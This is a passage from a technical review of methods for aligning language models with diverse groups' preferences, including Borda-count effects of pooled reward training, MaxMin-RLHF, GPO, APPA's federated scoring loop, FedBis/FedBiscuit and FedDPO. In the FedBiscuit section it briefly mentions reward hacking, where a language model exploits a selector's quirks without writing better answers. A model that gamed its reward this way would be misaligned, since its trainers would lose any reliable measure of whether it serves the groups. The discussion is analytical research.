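With more than two answers, a developer who pools the choices applies a particular voting rule, probably without knowing it. Siththaranjan and colleagues study what they call hidden context: anything that affects people's choices but is missing from the reward model's input. Membership of a group is one example. They define the Borda count of an answer a, after an old voting method, as its average probability of winning a comparison:

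BC(a) = (1/|A|) · Σ_b p(a, b)

Here A is the set of possible answers, |A| is their number, and p(a, b) is the share of the whole population that prefers a to b. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that ordinary Bradley–Terry training ranks answers exactly by their Borda count. The proof assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward model that can represent any function. It adds a small penalty on large rewards to ensure a single best solution. With only two answers, the Borda count gives the same winner as the pooled share.

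*Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) gives an example with three equally common types of reader who want summaries of different lengths.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reward for type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Reward for type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Reward for type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Chance of beating another length | 49.8% | 50.3% | 49.8% |

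The medium length wins the Borda count, although it has the lowest average reward and only type C prefers it, by a small margin. Shirali and colleagues think this promotes mediocrity. Others might call it a compromise, since nobody gets a summary they value at zero.

The two rankings often agree. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that they do if the hidden differences spread people's rewards in the same way for every answer, as random noise would. The rankings differ when a minority cares strongly about one particular answer. In their example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions, and most of its users come from well-off families. These users slightly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so pooled training makes the chatbot mention it less. Poorer students then miss information that could decide whether they can afford to study. Averaging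 rewards would protect these students, but Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that giving in to whoever has the most extreme preferences could also be dangerous.

The Borda count also depends on which pairs people happen to compare. Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two types of user and three answers, A, B and C. A ranks first when C makes up 2% of the alternatives, and B ranks first when C makes up 4%, even with unlimited data. They then estimated rewards from 1,519 questions in 19 Pew surveys. Changing the mix of comparisons could alter the Borda ranking for 306 of the questions and the top choice for 136. On a question about buying an electric car, the Borda winner ranked second or third within each group (Republicans, Democrats and everyone else).

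In federated training, milder differences between clients, such as supplying different comparisons or different amounts of data, are harmless only if the clients' preferences don't conflict. If they do conflict, the mix of comparisons can determine which client's favourite wins.

### What one reward model costs a group

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, ask how badly a single reward model serves a particular group u. If η(u) is the group's share of the feedback, training on everyone's choices recovers the pooled preference Σ_u η(u) · p_u. Chakraborty and colleagues measure the diversity of two groups by the total variation distance between their preferences, which for a single pair is just the difference between their probabilities. They assume that the reward is a linear function of features of the text, with parameters φ, and that the features never exceed a size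 D. They then show that

‖φ* − φ_u‖ ≥ ε · (1 − η(u)) / (4D)

where φ* are the parameters learned from everyone and φ_u those that fit group u. The number ε measures how much further u is from some group j than any other group is from j. If ε is positive, a second result follows for training with a KL penalty. The policy trained on the single reward scores lower, by u's own standards, than a policy trained for u alone. The guaranteed gap grows with ε and with 1 − η(u), so it is largest for small groups with unusual preferences.

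The condition on ε can exclude a group that pooling serves poorly. In the example with probabilities of 0.99, 0.25 and 0.25, group A is 0.74 away from B, while C is at distance 0 from B. So ε = 0.74 for A, and the theorem applies. For B, the only distant group is A, and C is just as far from A, so ε = 0 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Yet pooling also distorts B's preferences, replacing a reward difference of −1.10 with one of about −0.01.

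Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, which slightly overstates it. They compare a single policy with a separate policy for each group. If the groups' best policies differ, any single policy does worse by this standard for at least one group, including the one the paper proposes, which maximises the reward of the worst-off group. The theorem adds a minimum size for the loss and the reasons it grows.

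Their experiments show the loss in practice. GPT-4 played two groups of annotators with different preferences, and a single reward model learned from both.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the damage occurs by a ratio of 2:1, where the model already does worse for the minority than guessing.

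In a smaller test with GPT-2, 80% of the feedback favoured cheerful film reviews and 20% favoured short ones. The trained model learned to write cheerful reviews but not short ones. Training for the worst-off group instead produced reviews that were both cheerful and short, so a model can neglect a group's preferences even when they don't conflict with the majority's.

### What changes when the groups are known

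No method can reliably recover the average reward without information about who made each choice. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this for people who always choose the answer with the higher reward, even with unlimited comparisons. Shirali and colleagues extend the result to any formula in which the probability of choosing an answer changes continuously with reward, given at least two answers and two types of user. This limit does not apply to group clients, because each has its own reward signal.

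Shirali and colleagues go further and argue that a weighted sum, such as the average, is the only sensible way to combine Bradley–Terry rewards, because the zero point of each group's rewards is arbitrary. Suppose group A gives two answers rewards of 1 and 3, and group B gives them 4 and 2. A rule that chooses the answer with the higher minimum reward compares 1 with 2 and chooses the second. Adding 10 to all of A's rewards should make no difference, but the rule now compares 4 with 2 and chooses the first. A weighted sum leads to the same choice as before, because the extra 10 raises both answers' totals equally. The argument doesn't apply to scores with a fixed zero, such as those Srewa and colleagues use, which run from 0 to 1 and measure how closely an output matches a group's survey answers.

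Knowing the groups helps less with DPO, which skips the reward model. Shirali and colleagues show that if one member of every group judges each pair, a DPO-style loss can find the best policy for the average reward, but only by discarding every pair on which the groups disagree. In the three-group example, all three representatives choose answer 1 with probability 0.99 × 0.25 × 0.25, or 6.2%, and answer 2 with probability 0.01 × 0.75 × 0.75, or 0.6%. The log of this 11-to-1 ratio is 2.40, exactly three times the average reward difference of 0.80. The unanimous judgments are therefore enough to recover the average difference, but using only them discards 93% of the data. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three groups, no loss of this kind can use the remaining data and still guarantee the best policy.

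They recommend training a separate reward model for each group and having the server average the scores, which is close to what a federated system with groups as clients already does. The gain over ignoring the groups may be moderate. They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on choices by three simulated types of annotator who preferred different response lengths. The loss that uses only pairs on which all three types agreed raised agreement with the true average reward from 89.6% to 93.9% for reward models, and from 67.4% to 71.7% for DPO.

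Separate clients also solve the problem only between groups. Each client still pools its members' choices without identifying who made them. A country's reward model ranks answers by a Borda count of its own citizens' preferences, so a minority within the country can lose out just as a small group can in a central dataset.

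## Groups that score the server's answers

When each group has its own reward signal, the language model can stay on the server. The server sends the model's answers to the groups, and each group sends back one number per answer. Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki built such a system in two stages. *PluralLLM*, from March 2025, trains a small model that predicts how a group would answer survey questions, including questions the group never answered. Their papers of December 2025 and April 2026 use those predictions to score a language model's answers during reinforcement learning.

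### Predicting a group's opinions from a few examples

The predictor comes from *Group Preference Optimization*, or GPO, which trained it centrally. Training on the survey records repeats four steps:

1. An existing language model, Alpaca-7B, converts the question and answer in each record into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. The program splits one group's records at random into context records, which keep their shares, and targets, whose shares it hides.
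3. A small transformer with six layers takes in both kinds of record and outputs a score for each target.
4. A softmax function turns the scores for one question's answers into shares that add up to 1.

All the answers to one question go on the same side of the split. Otherwise the predictor could find a missing share by subtracting the others from 100%.

Training adjusts the predictor's parameters θ to maximise

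E[ Σᵢ log p_θ(yᵢ | x₁, y₁, …, xₘ, yₘ, xᵢ) ]

where x is an embedding, y is a share, m is the number of context records, and the sum runs over the targets. The average covers different groups and different values of m, from 10 to 100. The predictor therefore has to infer the rest of a group's opinions from whatever part it receives.

GPO differs from an ordinary transformer in two ways. The order of the context records does not affect its predictions, because the order reveals nothing about the group, and its prediction for one target cannot influence its prediction for another. After training on 60% of the countries, GPO scored 0.820 on the remaining countries, compared with 0.782 for an ordinary transformer. The score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a measure of the difference between two sets of shares, so a perfect prediction would score 1.

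The predictor's input does not name the group, so inputs for different groups differ only in their context records. Adding a description of the group lowered the score on the US data from 0.946 to 0.926.

This arrangement suits clients with little data. Training a separate reward model for each group on 15 or 20 records worked worse than fine-tuning a language model on the same records, probably because the reward model overfitted. GPO used the same number of records from each new group but could also draw on patterns it had learned from other groups. On the country data, it beat the next-best method by 8.4%.

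### Training the predictor across clients

Srewa and colleagues kept the transformer and its loss but left each group's records with that group's client. Each client trains a copy of the predictor, and the server combines the copies with FedAvg. At this stage the clients send model parameters, but only those of the small predictor.

Training on 60% of the groups lasted 1,300 rounds, and every client ran six local epochs in each round. The central version, used for comparison, trained for 1,300 epochs. The results are averages over four random seeds.

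The federated version converged at round 634 and the central one at epoch 1,180, which Srewa and colleagues describe as 46% faster. But a round is a different unit from an epoch. In one central epoch, each group supplies one random sample of questions and the model updates once on it. In one federated round, each group does this six times. If eight of GPO's 14 countries took part in training, which is about 60%, the comparison looks like this:

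| Work done by the point of convergence | Federated | Central |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounds or epochs | 634 | 1,180 |
| Updates on each group's data | 3,804 | 1,180 |
| Updates on all eight groups' data | 30,432 | 9,440 |
| Updates in sequence, if clients work simultaneously | 3,804 | 9,440 |

The federated version did about 3.2 times as much computing as the central version. It could still finish sooner, because its eight clients can work at once while the central version processes the groups one after another. Whether it would depends on how long the 634 exchanges with the server take, which a simulation on one machine does not measure. Each version also had its own convergence target, 95% of its own final loss.

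On the held-out groups, the federated predictor's alignment score was about 4% higher. It also received six times as much training (7,800 local epochs per group compared with 1,300), which may explain some or all of the gain. A fairer test would give both versions the same number of updates.

The Fairness Index was close to 1 for both and differed by about 0.04% on average before convergence. The index is not very sensitive to differences between groups. For example, two groups with alignment scores of 0.75 and 0.85 have a mean of 0.80 and a standard deviation of 0.05, so CoV² is 0.004 and the index is 0.996.

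The experiment does support the more modest claim that leaving the records with the groups did not noticeably harm the predictor. This is plausible even though the groups disagree, because the predictor receives some of a group's own answers along with each question. It can therefore learn that Greeks and Swedes answer differently without having to find one answer that fits both.

### The scoring loop

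After training the predictor, the server freezes it and prepares the language model. In *APPA* (April 2026), Srewa and colleagues first fine-tune this model on the most common answer to each question across all groups. In a real federation, the server would have to get these answers from the clients somehow, because they summarise the clients' data.

The policy's main task is to state what share of people would choose each option. For the question about Germany's influence in the European Union, it must write four decimals that add up to 1, in the order of the options. Reinforcement learning then repeats the following steps:

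1. The policy answers a batch of survey questions, and the server sends these rollouts to every client.
2. Each client picks a few examples from its own records and gives them to the frozen predictor along with the question.
3. The predictor outputs the shares it expects for that group.
4. The client compares them with the policy's shares and calculates a reward between 0 and 1.
5. The client returns this group reward to the server.
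6. The server combines the group rewards into one number, using one of several possible rules, and updates the policy with PPO.

The reward also includes a format score, because early versions of the policy often wrote too many numbers or shares that did not add up to 1. The group reward has a weight of 0.85 and the format score 0.15. An answer the program cannot read gets zero.

In December 2025, Srewa and colleagues ran the loop on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, with countries as clients. *APPA* added Llama-3.2-3B, Qwen3-0.6B and the US demographic groups. Gemma-2-2B's average reward on the country questions was 0.786 after fine-tuning and rose to 0.839 with a plain average of the group rewards. Qwen3-0.6B's stayed at about 0.73 with the plain average, although other ways of combining the rewards did better.

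The loop puts little load on the clients. At four bytes per number, 1,000 rewards take up 4 kilobytes, and the clients never load the policy. Someone has to run Alpaca-7B to produce the embeddings, but the server could do this once for all the survey questions and send the results to the clients.

The prompt is about what "a typical group" would choose and does not include any group's name, so every client scores the same shares. Those shares cannot match two groups that differ. The system therefore produces a compromise model that cannot give the Greek view to one user and the Swedish view to another.

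### Four ways to score an answer

Suppose a question has four options, and the policy outputs shares of 0.50, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.10. The predictor gives 0.60, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.10 for group A, and 0.20, 0.40, 0.30 and 0.10 for group B. In the formulas below, p stands for the policy's shares, q for the predictor's and K for the number of options.

**Wasserstein reward.** The Wasserstein distance W₁ measures how much share has to move, and how far, to turn one list into the other. When the options lie in a row, one step apart, it is the sum of the differences between the running totals:

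r = 1 − W₁(p, q)/(K − 1), with W₁ = Σₖ |Pₖ − Qₖ|

Here Pₖ and Qₖ are the total shares of the first k options, and k runs from 1 to K − 1.

| | First option | First two | First three | W₁ | Reward |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy's running total | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.90 | | |
| Group A's running total | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.967 |
| Group B's running total | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.867 |

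For A, a share of 0.10 has to move one step, which is a distance of 0.10. Dividing by 3, the greatest possible distance, gives 0.033, so the reward is 1 − 0.033 = 0.967. The policy is four times as far from B, so B's reward is 0.867.

**Jensen–Shannon reward.** This compares each list with the midpoint m = (p + q)/2:

r = 1 − [½ KL(p ‖ m) + ½ KL(q ‖ m)]

With logarithms to base 2, the part in brackets lies between 0 and 1. The order of the options has no effect. The December paper instead used the KL divergence from q to p, which becomes infinite if the policy assigns 0.00 to an option that the group sometimes chooses. Comparing both lists with their midpoint avoids this.

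**Cosine reward.** This treats the two lists as arrows and measures the angle between them:

r = ½ (1 + p · q / (‖p‖ ‖q‖))

It also ignores the order of the options. Since shares cannot be negative, the cosine is never below 0 and the reward is never below 0.5. *APPA* reports it as a secondary measure.

**Borda reward.** In a second task, the policy ranks the options, and the client ranks them by predicted share. With four options, the policy earns 4 points for matching the client's first place, 3 for second, 2 for third and 1 for fourth, and the client divides the total by 10. If the policy ranks the options 1, 2, 3, 4 and B ranks them 2, 3, 1, 4, only the last place matches, so the reward is 0.1.

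This measure differs from the Borda count that describes pooled training, and it is crude. Against a group ranking of 2, 3, 4, 1, the policy's ranking scores 0, the same as against a complete reversal, even though it puts options 2, 3 and 4 in the right order. In the December paper, Srewa and colleagues also tried Kendall's tau, which distinguishes these cases because it counts the pairs of options that two rankings place in the same order. They prefer the Borda reward, which they consider more stable when there are few options.

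High rewards are easier to get than they seem. The next table adds a second answer, which gives every option 0.25 regardless of the question.

| Reward | Policy's answer, group A | Policy's answer, group B | Equal shares, group A | Equal shares, group B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wasserstein | 0.967 | 0.867 | 0.767 | 0.900 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.984 | 0.920 | 0.897 | 0.960 |
| Cosine | 0.990 | 0.891 | 0.886 | 0.956 |

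Group B gives the uninformative answer a higher reward than the policy's answer on all three measures. An average reward of 0.85 may therefore be only slightly better than what an uninformative answer earns. PPO can still learn from such scores, even from a high starting level, because it reinforces answers that do better than expected. However, readers need to compare the results with those of the untrained model. The two papers also define the Wasserstein "reward" differently. In December, it was the distance itself, so lower was better, while *APPA* subtracts the distance from 1.

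### Whether the options have an order

The Wasserstein reward suits questions whose answers run from "a great deal" to "not at all", because it penalizes a near miss less than a distant one. *APPA* uses this reward for the US questions, which the paper describes as mostly ordered, and the Jensen–Shannon reward for the country questions, which mostly have unordered options.

The answer options for the US questions may be less ordered than this implies. Merzlyakova, Padó and Weeber (2026), in *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models*, found that only about 40% of the answer sets in OpinionQA have a clear order. One of their examples asks whether men or women in high political office are more honest and ethical, with the options "men are better", "women are better" and "no difference". Numbering these 1, 2 and 3 puts "men are better" closer to "women are better"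 than to "no difference".

The order of the answer options can change the reward considerably. Most Greeks answered the question about Germany's influence with "too much", and most Swedes with "about right". Suppose the policy outputs the Swedish shares and the Greek client scores them against the Greek shares. The Wasserstein reward is 0.52 if the options keep the order in the data file, with "too little" in the middle, and 0.76 if "about right" is in the middle, where it belongs. The December experiments used the Wasserstein reward on questions from this collection.

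### A score against a prediction

In *APPA*, the client compares the policy with the predicted shares even when it may hold the real survey result for that question. The reported alignment scores use the same predictions, so they measure agreement with the predictor and do not reveal its errors.

On the US groups, a Gemma-2-2B policy trained on the plain average of the rewards reached an average Wasserstein score of 0.860, a distance of 0.140 from the predictions. After training on 60% of the US groups, GPO's central predictor scored 0.926 on held-out ones, a distance of 0.074 from the real survey. If the federated predictor is equally accurate on *APPA*'s questions, the policy's distance from the survey is between 0.066 and 0.214, so its true alignment could be anywhere from roughly 0.79 to 0.93. Gemma-2-2B scored 0.763 before any training, so the training probably brought it closer to the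 groups' real opinions, but the size of the improvement is uncertain. Clients could measure the policy's true alignment by setting aside some of their actual survey results and testing the final policy against them.

The predictor may also be less accurate for some groups than for others. It uses the same parameters for every group, and only the context records differ. If two groups gave the same answers to the sampled questions, it will predict the same shares for both on every other question. If a country usually agrees with its neighbours but differs sharply on one subject, the predictor will probably place it close to their view on that subject, unless the sample includes a question about it. The country's client then rewards the policy for agreeing with the neighbours.

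FedAvg's weights could make this worse for groups with few records, since those groups have less influence on the predictor's parameters. The sample also changes from question to question, which adds noise to the reward. Larger samples would help, but the number of records a group has limits the size of its sample.

### Stating opinions and writing answers

*Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) calls the task of matching a group's opinion shares the distributional alignment problem. It measures the error as half the sum of the absolute differences between the model's shares and the group's, and treats how the model expresses its shares as a separate choice. Santurkar and colleagues read the shares from the model's probabilities for the next token, such as the letter of an answer, while the policy in *APPA* writes them out as numbers.

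The choice matters because a model can state shares correctly without answering in those proportions. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose one of two options with probabilities of 70% and 30%. It chose the first in all 200 attempts. They also used GPT-4o to estimate public opinion on 100 OpinionQA questions. The average error was 0.22 when it stated the shares directly and 0.46 when they counted the answers it gave in the roles of 100 different people.

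The policy in *APPA* may therefore produce a better list of shares without changing what it writes when a user asks for its opinion. Its shares might correctly show that Europeans are divided over Germany while its written answers favor the same side every time. Merzlyakova and colleagues found a related problem when they gave three models 158 OpinionQA questions about gender in several formats. Mistral-7B was closest to public opinion on multiple-choice and open-ended questions, but furthest from it when rating its agreement on a scale. Gemma-3-12B showed the opposite pattern. A model's alignment in one format is therefore weak evidence of its alignment in another.

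Training on opinion shares can also have side effects. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B so that the probabilities of its answer letters matched the OpinionQA shares. The average Wasserstein distance was 0.13 on unseen questions, compared with 0.22 for the original model across the whole dataset, so the training carried over to new questions. How well it carried over to other topics depended on how closely they were related to the training topics. On unrelated tasks, the changes were hard to predict. A model trained on survey answers from the game show *Family Feud* lost some of its creative ability. Jo used supervised training on one small model, and PPO's penalty for moving away from the starting policy may limit such damage. Srewa and colleagues report results only for the survey tasks, so it is unclear whether their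 policies changed in other ways.

A policy that always answered survey questions in the right proportions might still not write answers that the groups like, since opinions about Germany reveal little about what people want from a chatbot. But the loop does not require multiple-choice questions. *Group Preference Optimization* describes how its predictor could handle longer texts, either by predicting which of two answers a group prefers or by predicting the group's rating on a scale from 1 to 7. The server would send out ordinary chatbot answers, and each client would return the predicted rating as its reward. To make these predictions, the clients would need their members' judgements of chatbot answers instead of survey results. *Group Preference Optimization* did not test this version, and in *APPA* Srewa and colleagues call designing group rewards for longer texts an open challenge.

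## Groups that train models and send updates

When groups only return scores, the server does all the language model training. In a second family of designs, each client trains a model on its own preference data and sends back the parameters, which the server averages. The clients may train a small model that evaluates answers, as in FedBis, or the language model itself, as in FedDPO and FedRLHF.

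No published experiment with these methods uses demographic groups as clients. The clients are hired annotators, film fans, imaginary review websites or portions of a dataset. The methods could run unchanged with countries or age bands as clients, but some steps that hardly matter for 200 anonymous users would then determine which group's preferences prevail.

### A judge that picks the better answer

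FedBis (federated binary selector) is the simpler of two methods by Wu and colleagues. They considered having every client train a reward model but rejected this as too demanding for users' devices. A reward model's loss compares two separately calculated scores, so the device has to keep the intermediate results of both calculations in memory until it has computed the gradient.

A binary selector takes the question and both answers as one text and outputs "A" or "B", so it needs only one calculation per pair. A reward model processes the question twice, once with each answer, so the selector saves more when the question is long. For a 300-word post with two 50-word summaries, a reward model processes 700 words in total and a selector processes 400. For a 50-word question with two 300-word answers, the totals are 700 and 650.

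The whole procedure has five steps:

1. The server sends the selector's LoRA parameters to a few randomly chosen clients.
2. Each of these clients trains the selector for 30 steps on its own choices and returns the new parameters.
3. The server averages them with FedAvg and starts another round, up to 500 in total.
4. The language model writes several answers to each of the server's own prompts, and the finished selector picks a winner from every pair.
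5. The server trains the language model on these synthetic choices with DPO.

The clients take no part in the last two steps and never handle the language model. The server can reuse the selector to train a different model.

A selector gives no score, so it cannot directly supply the rewards that PPO needs. Ranking four answers takes six comparisons, and the results may be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. The synthetic data also record only the winner of each pair. If the selector gives answer 1 a 55% chance of being the better one, DPO receives the same label as if the chance were 99%. A narrow majority among the clients can therefore become a firm preference in the language model. Drawing each label at random with the selector's probability would avoid this but would make the data noisier.

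### Several judges and a vote

Wu and colleagues saw two weaknesses in a single selector. Clients with different preferences pull it in different directions, and the language model may learn to exploit its quirks without writing better answers, which is known as reward hacking. Their second method, FedBiscuit, trains several selectors and minimises

Σₘ pₘ · minᵤ Fₘ(φᵤ)

where pₘ is the weight of client m and Fₘ(φᵤ) is the loss of selector u on that client's data. Each client counts only towards the selector that fits it best. The number of selectors is odd, so that a vote between two answers always has a winner.

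Training begins with a warm-up of 50 rounds for each selector. The server picks clients at random, so the selectors train on different data and end up slightly different. The server then sends all the selectors to every client, and each client reports each selector's loss on a few choices that it kept out of training. The server assigns each client to the selector with the lowest loss. If too many clients have the same best selector, the server caps that cluster and moves the rest to their next-best selectors, until the cluster sizes differ by at most one. It repeats this grouping every 50 or 100 rounds.

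After training, the selectors vote on each pair of synthetic answers, and the majority decides the label for DPO. FedBiscuit therefore still produces one language model for everyone and does not test whether clusters help when each has its own model.

The grouping adds traffic. With 53 clients, three selectors and seven groupings, the server sends 1,113 selectors in addition to the 2,500 it sends during 500 ordinary rounds with five clients each.

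### What the benchmark found

Wu and colleagues tested both methods on their summary task, with 53 annotators as clients, and on their question-answering task, with 200 simulated clients. For the summary task, a model called Auto-J judged the trained model's summaries against human-written ones for 6,553 posts. The next table gives the share of comparisons the trained model won.

| Language model | Selector | FedBis | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors |
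| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2B | Qwen-2 (0.5B) | 86.7% | 78.5% | 74.0% |
| Gemma-2B | Gemma (2B) | 77.3% | 83.8% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-2B | LLaMA-2 (7B) | 82.6% | 81.9% | 79.3% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Qwen-2 (0.5B) | 89.6% | 83.3% | 82.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Gemma (2B) | 86.2% | 91.3% | 89.9% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | LLaMA-2 (7B) | 91.9% | 90.8% | 90.5% |

Every version beat the untrained models, which won 67.3% (Gemma) and 76.8% (LLaMA) of their comparisons. FedDPO, the baseline in which clients train the language model directly, lowered Gemma's rate to 49.0% and left LLaMA's at 77.0%. Wu and colleagues suggest that FedDPO did poorly because the answers in the clients' data did not resemble the model's own. FedBis trains the language model on its own answers. This difference would matter just as much if all the data were in one place, so FedDPO's poor result is not clear evidence against federated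 training of the language model.

Clustering lost to the single selector in four of the six rows. Wu and colleagues attribute this to the annotators' consensus, which left few differences for the clusters to capture. That would explain a tie better than a loss of eight points. The training schedule may explain the rest. FedBis trains its one selector for 500 rounds, while each FedBiscuit selector gets 50 rounds of warm-up and then shares the remaining rounds with the others. FedBiscuit also updates its selectors by a more cautious formula:

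new φᵤ = (1 − Σ pₘ) · old φᵤ + Σ pₘ · φₘ

The sums cover only the clients that trained selector u in that round. Five of the 53 equally weighted clients take part in each round, and they are split among three selectors, so each selector's new parameters get a weight of about 3%. Unless the code rescales the updates, 350 clustered rounds move a selector about as far as 11 ordinary rounds would. The experiment may therefore mostly compare one well-trained selector with several poorly trained ones.

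For question answering, GPT-4 Turbo compared the trained model's answers with GPT-4's on 805 instructions, with a correction for answer length. The server's prompts came from Reddit, with two or four answers to each, or from SafeRLHF, a collection of prompts for safety training.

| Language model | Server's prompts | FedBis | FedBiscuit, 3 selectors | FedBiscuit, 5 selectors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
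| Gemma-2B | Reddit, 2 answers | 3.85 ± 0.25% | 3.70 ± 0.24% | 3.98 ± 0.24% |
| Gemma-2B | Reddit, 4 answers | 3.66 ± 0.25% | 4.14 ± 0.27% | 3.80 ± 0.27% |
| Gemma-2B | SafeRLHF | 4.58 ± 0.30% | 4.03 ± 0.28% | 3.85 ± 0.27% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Reddit, 2 answers | 5.06 ± 0.30% | 5.04 ± 0.31% | 5.42 ± 0.32% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | Reddit, 4 answers | 5.08 ± 0.31% | 5.34 ± 0.32% | 4.81 ± 0.28% |
| LLaMA-2-7B | SafeRLHF | 5.25 ± 0.32% | 5.63 ± 0.34% | 5.42 ± 0.35% |

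FedBiscuit scored higher than FedBis in seven of the twelve comparisons, but the error ranges overlapped in all seven. The only comparison without overlap was on Gemma with SafeRLHF prompts, where FedBis beat FedBiscuit with five selectors. FedDPO scored 3.28% on Gemma and 4.98% on LLaMA, compared with 2.40% and 4.80% for the untrained models.

These scores show that training with the selectors led the language models to give answers that other AI judges favor. Neither evaluation compares the final answers with the preferences of the 53 annotators or the 200 simulated users, so it is unclear whether the clients got what they wanted. A benchmark for group clients would have to score the final model separately for each group.

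### Training the language model at the clients

In FedDPO, each client trains its own copy of the language model with the DPO loss, and the server averages the LoRA parameters. Ye and colleagues keep the same instruction-tuned model as the frozen reference throughout, which helps preserve the trained model's ability to follow instructions.

Jiang (2026), in *Distributed Direct Preference Optimization*, proved a convergence theorem for this scheme. If all N clients take part in every round and the step size η is small enough, then

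(1/R) Σᵣ E‖∇F(θᵣ)‖² ≤ 2(F(θ₀) − F*)/(ηER) + 2Lηζ²/N + 8L²η²Eκ²

The left side is the squared gradient of the clients' average loss F, averaged over R rounds, which is near zero once training has settled. F* is the lowest possible loss, E is the number of local steps per round, ζ² is the noise in the gradients, and L limits how quickly the gradient can change. The term with κ² comes from differences between clients. For any shared model, κ² is an upper limit on the average squared distance between a client's gradient and the average gradient, so it can be zero if all clients have the same preferences and data.

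Running more rounds shrinks only the first term. Halving the step size cuts the κ² term to a quarter, but it also doubles the first term, so training takes longer. Jiang adds a lower bound proportional to Eκ²/S, where S is the number of clients per round, to argue that no algorithm can avoid this dependence in the worst case. This lower bound is hard to reconcile with the upper bound, which goes to zero if the step size shrinks slowly as the number of rounds grows. The proof also assumes a policy much simpler than a transformer, though Jiang expects the qualitative conclusions to carry over.

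FedDPO can converge in this sense without satisfying its clients. Suppose two groups of equal size unanimously choose opposite answers from the same pair. Their average DPO loss is lowest when the policy favors neither answer more than the reference model does. The two groups' gradients then cancel exactly, so FedDPO has converged even though neither group has gained anything.

In *Personalized Federated Direct Preference Optimization via LoRA Adapters*, Jiang and Sarkar (2026) try to reduce the κ² term by giving each client a private adapter for its own tastes while the server averages the rest of the model. In a test with five clients and DistilGPT-2 (82 million parameters), the measured κ² fell from about 1,500 to between 150 and 200, partly because training had advanced. The clients' accuracy was about the same as with plain FedDPO, and it was measured only on the 120 pairs each client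 had trained on.

### Results when clients want different things

The best evidence on how these methods handle conflict comes from Koo and colleagues, who gave half their clients only helpfulness data and the other half only harmlessness data. They used GPT-4o to compare each trained model with a frozen baseline, so a win rate of 50% means no improvement. With ten clients and Qwen-2 0.5B, FedDPO reached 48.1% on helpfulness and 77.3% on harmlessness, while FedBiscuit reached 48.9% and 75.1%. The differences are within the error ranges, so FedBiscuit's use of several selectors and a vote gave no visible advantage, even though the clients fell into two distinct clusters.

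Koo and colleagues also varied the share of clients on each side.

| Clients with helpfulness data | FedBiscuit, helpfulness | FedBiscuit, harmlessness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 51.2% | 70.2% |
| 70% | 49.1% | 72.1% |
| 50% | 48.9% | 75.1% |
| 30% | 45.3% | 75.5% |
| 20% | 44.2% | 78.2% |

Each side does better when it has more clients, as expected from averaging and voting. But the effect is moderate, and even with a four-to-one majority for helpfulness, the model barely beat the baseline on helpfulness, so conflict between the two sides is probably not the only problem. Harmlessness may be easier for a small model to learn, since refusing a request takes less skill than answering it well. A model trained centrally on the same choices would help separate these causes, but the comparison does not include one.

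With 100 clients, each holding less data, FedDPO fell to 41.5% on helpfulness and 67.2% on harmlessness, and FedBiscuit fell to 42.3% and 69.4%. Koo and colleagues' own method did better in every setting, scoring 66.5% and 89.2% with ten clients. Their method gives the language model a numerical description of each client's preferences, so a single compromise doesn't have to serve everyone.

### Running the whole loop locally

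FedRLHF moves even more of the work to the clients. In each round, a client of Fan and colleagues generates output with its copy of the policy, collects feedback on it, takes several reinforcement-learning steps and sends the change in parameters to the server. The server adds the plain average of these changes to the shared policy. Client k trains on the reward

Rₖ = Rₖ⁰ + λHₖ

Here Rₖ⁰ is a reward that needs no human input, such as a measure of fluency. Hₖ is the feedback from that client's users, and λ sets how much weight it gets. This loop needs new judgements as the policy changes, either from people or from a local reward model that imitates them, whereas FedDPO reuses stored choices.

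Fan and colleagues call the framework "convergence-guaranteed". Their theorem is

E[J(θ*) − J(θ_avg)] ≤ (L/(μT)) · (J(θ*) − J(θ₀)) + (G² + σ²)/(2μK) + (L/μ) · λH_max

J is the expected total reward averaged over the K clients, θ* is the best possible policy, and θ_avg is the average of the shared policies over T rounds. G limits the size of each client's gradient, σ² limits the noise, and H_max limits the size of the feedback. L again limits how quickly the gradient can change. The constant μ comes from an assumption that the gradient is small only near the best policy, so training never gets stuck elsewhere.

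Only the first term shrinks with more rounds. The second shrinks with more clients, but this helps little when the clients are eight groups. The third shrinks with neither, and it grows with the weight given to human feedback. When each prompt gets a single answer, feedback can raise or lower the reward by at most λH_max, so it can account for at most 2λH_max of the difference in reward between the best policy and any other. The third term alone is at least 2λH_max when L is at least twice μ. A policy that ignored all the feedback and maximised the rest of the reward would then still satisfy the theorem's bound.

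The bound also has no term for how far the clients disagree, which is where it differs most from Jiang's theorem. For given values of the constants, it is the same for ten clients with identical tastes and ten clients with opposite ones. Two steps in the proof make this possible:

- **Local movement.** Fan and colleagues drop a term for the distance that each client moves from the shared model during local training, on the grounds that it is negligible for small step sizes. But the theorem sets the step size η to 1/(Lτ), where τ is the number of local steps. The product ητ is then always 1/L and need not be small. The dropped term is where client drift would enter.
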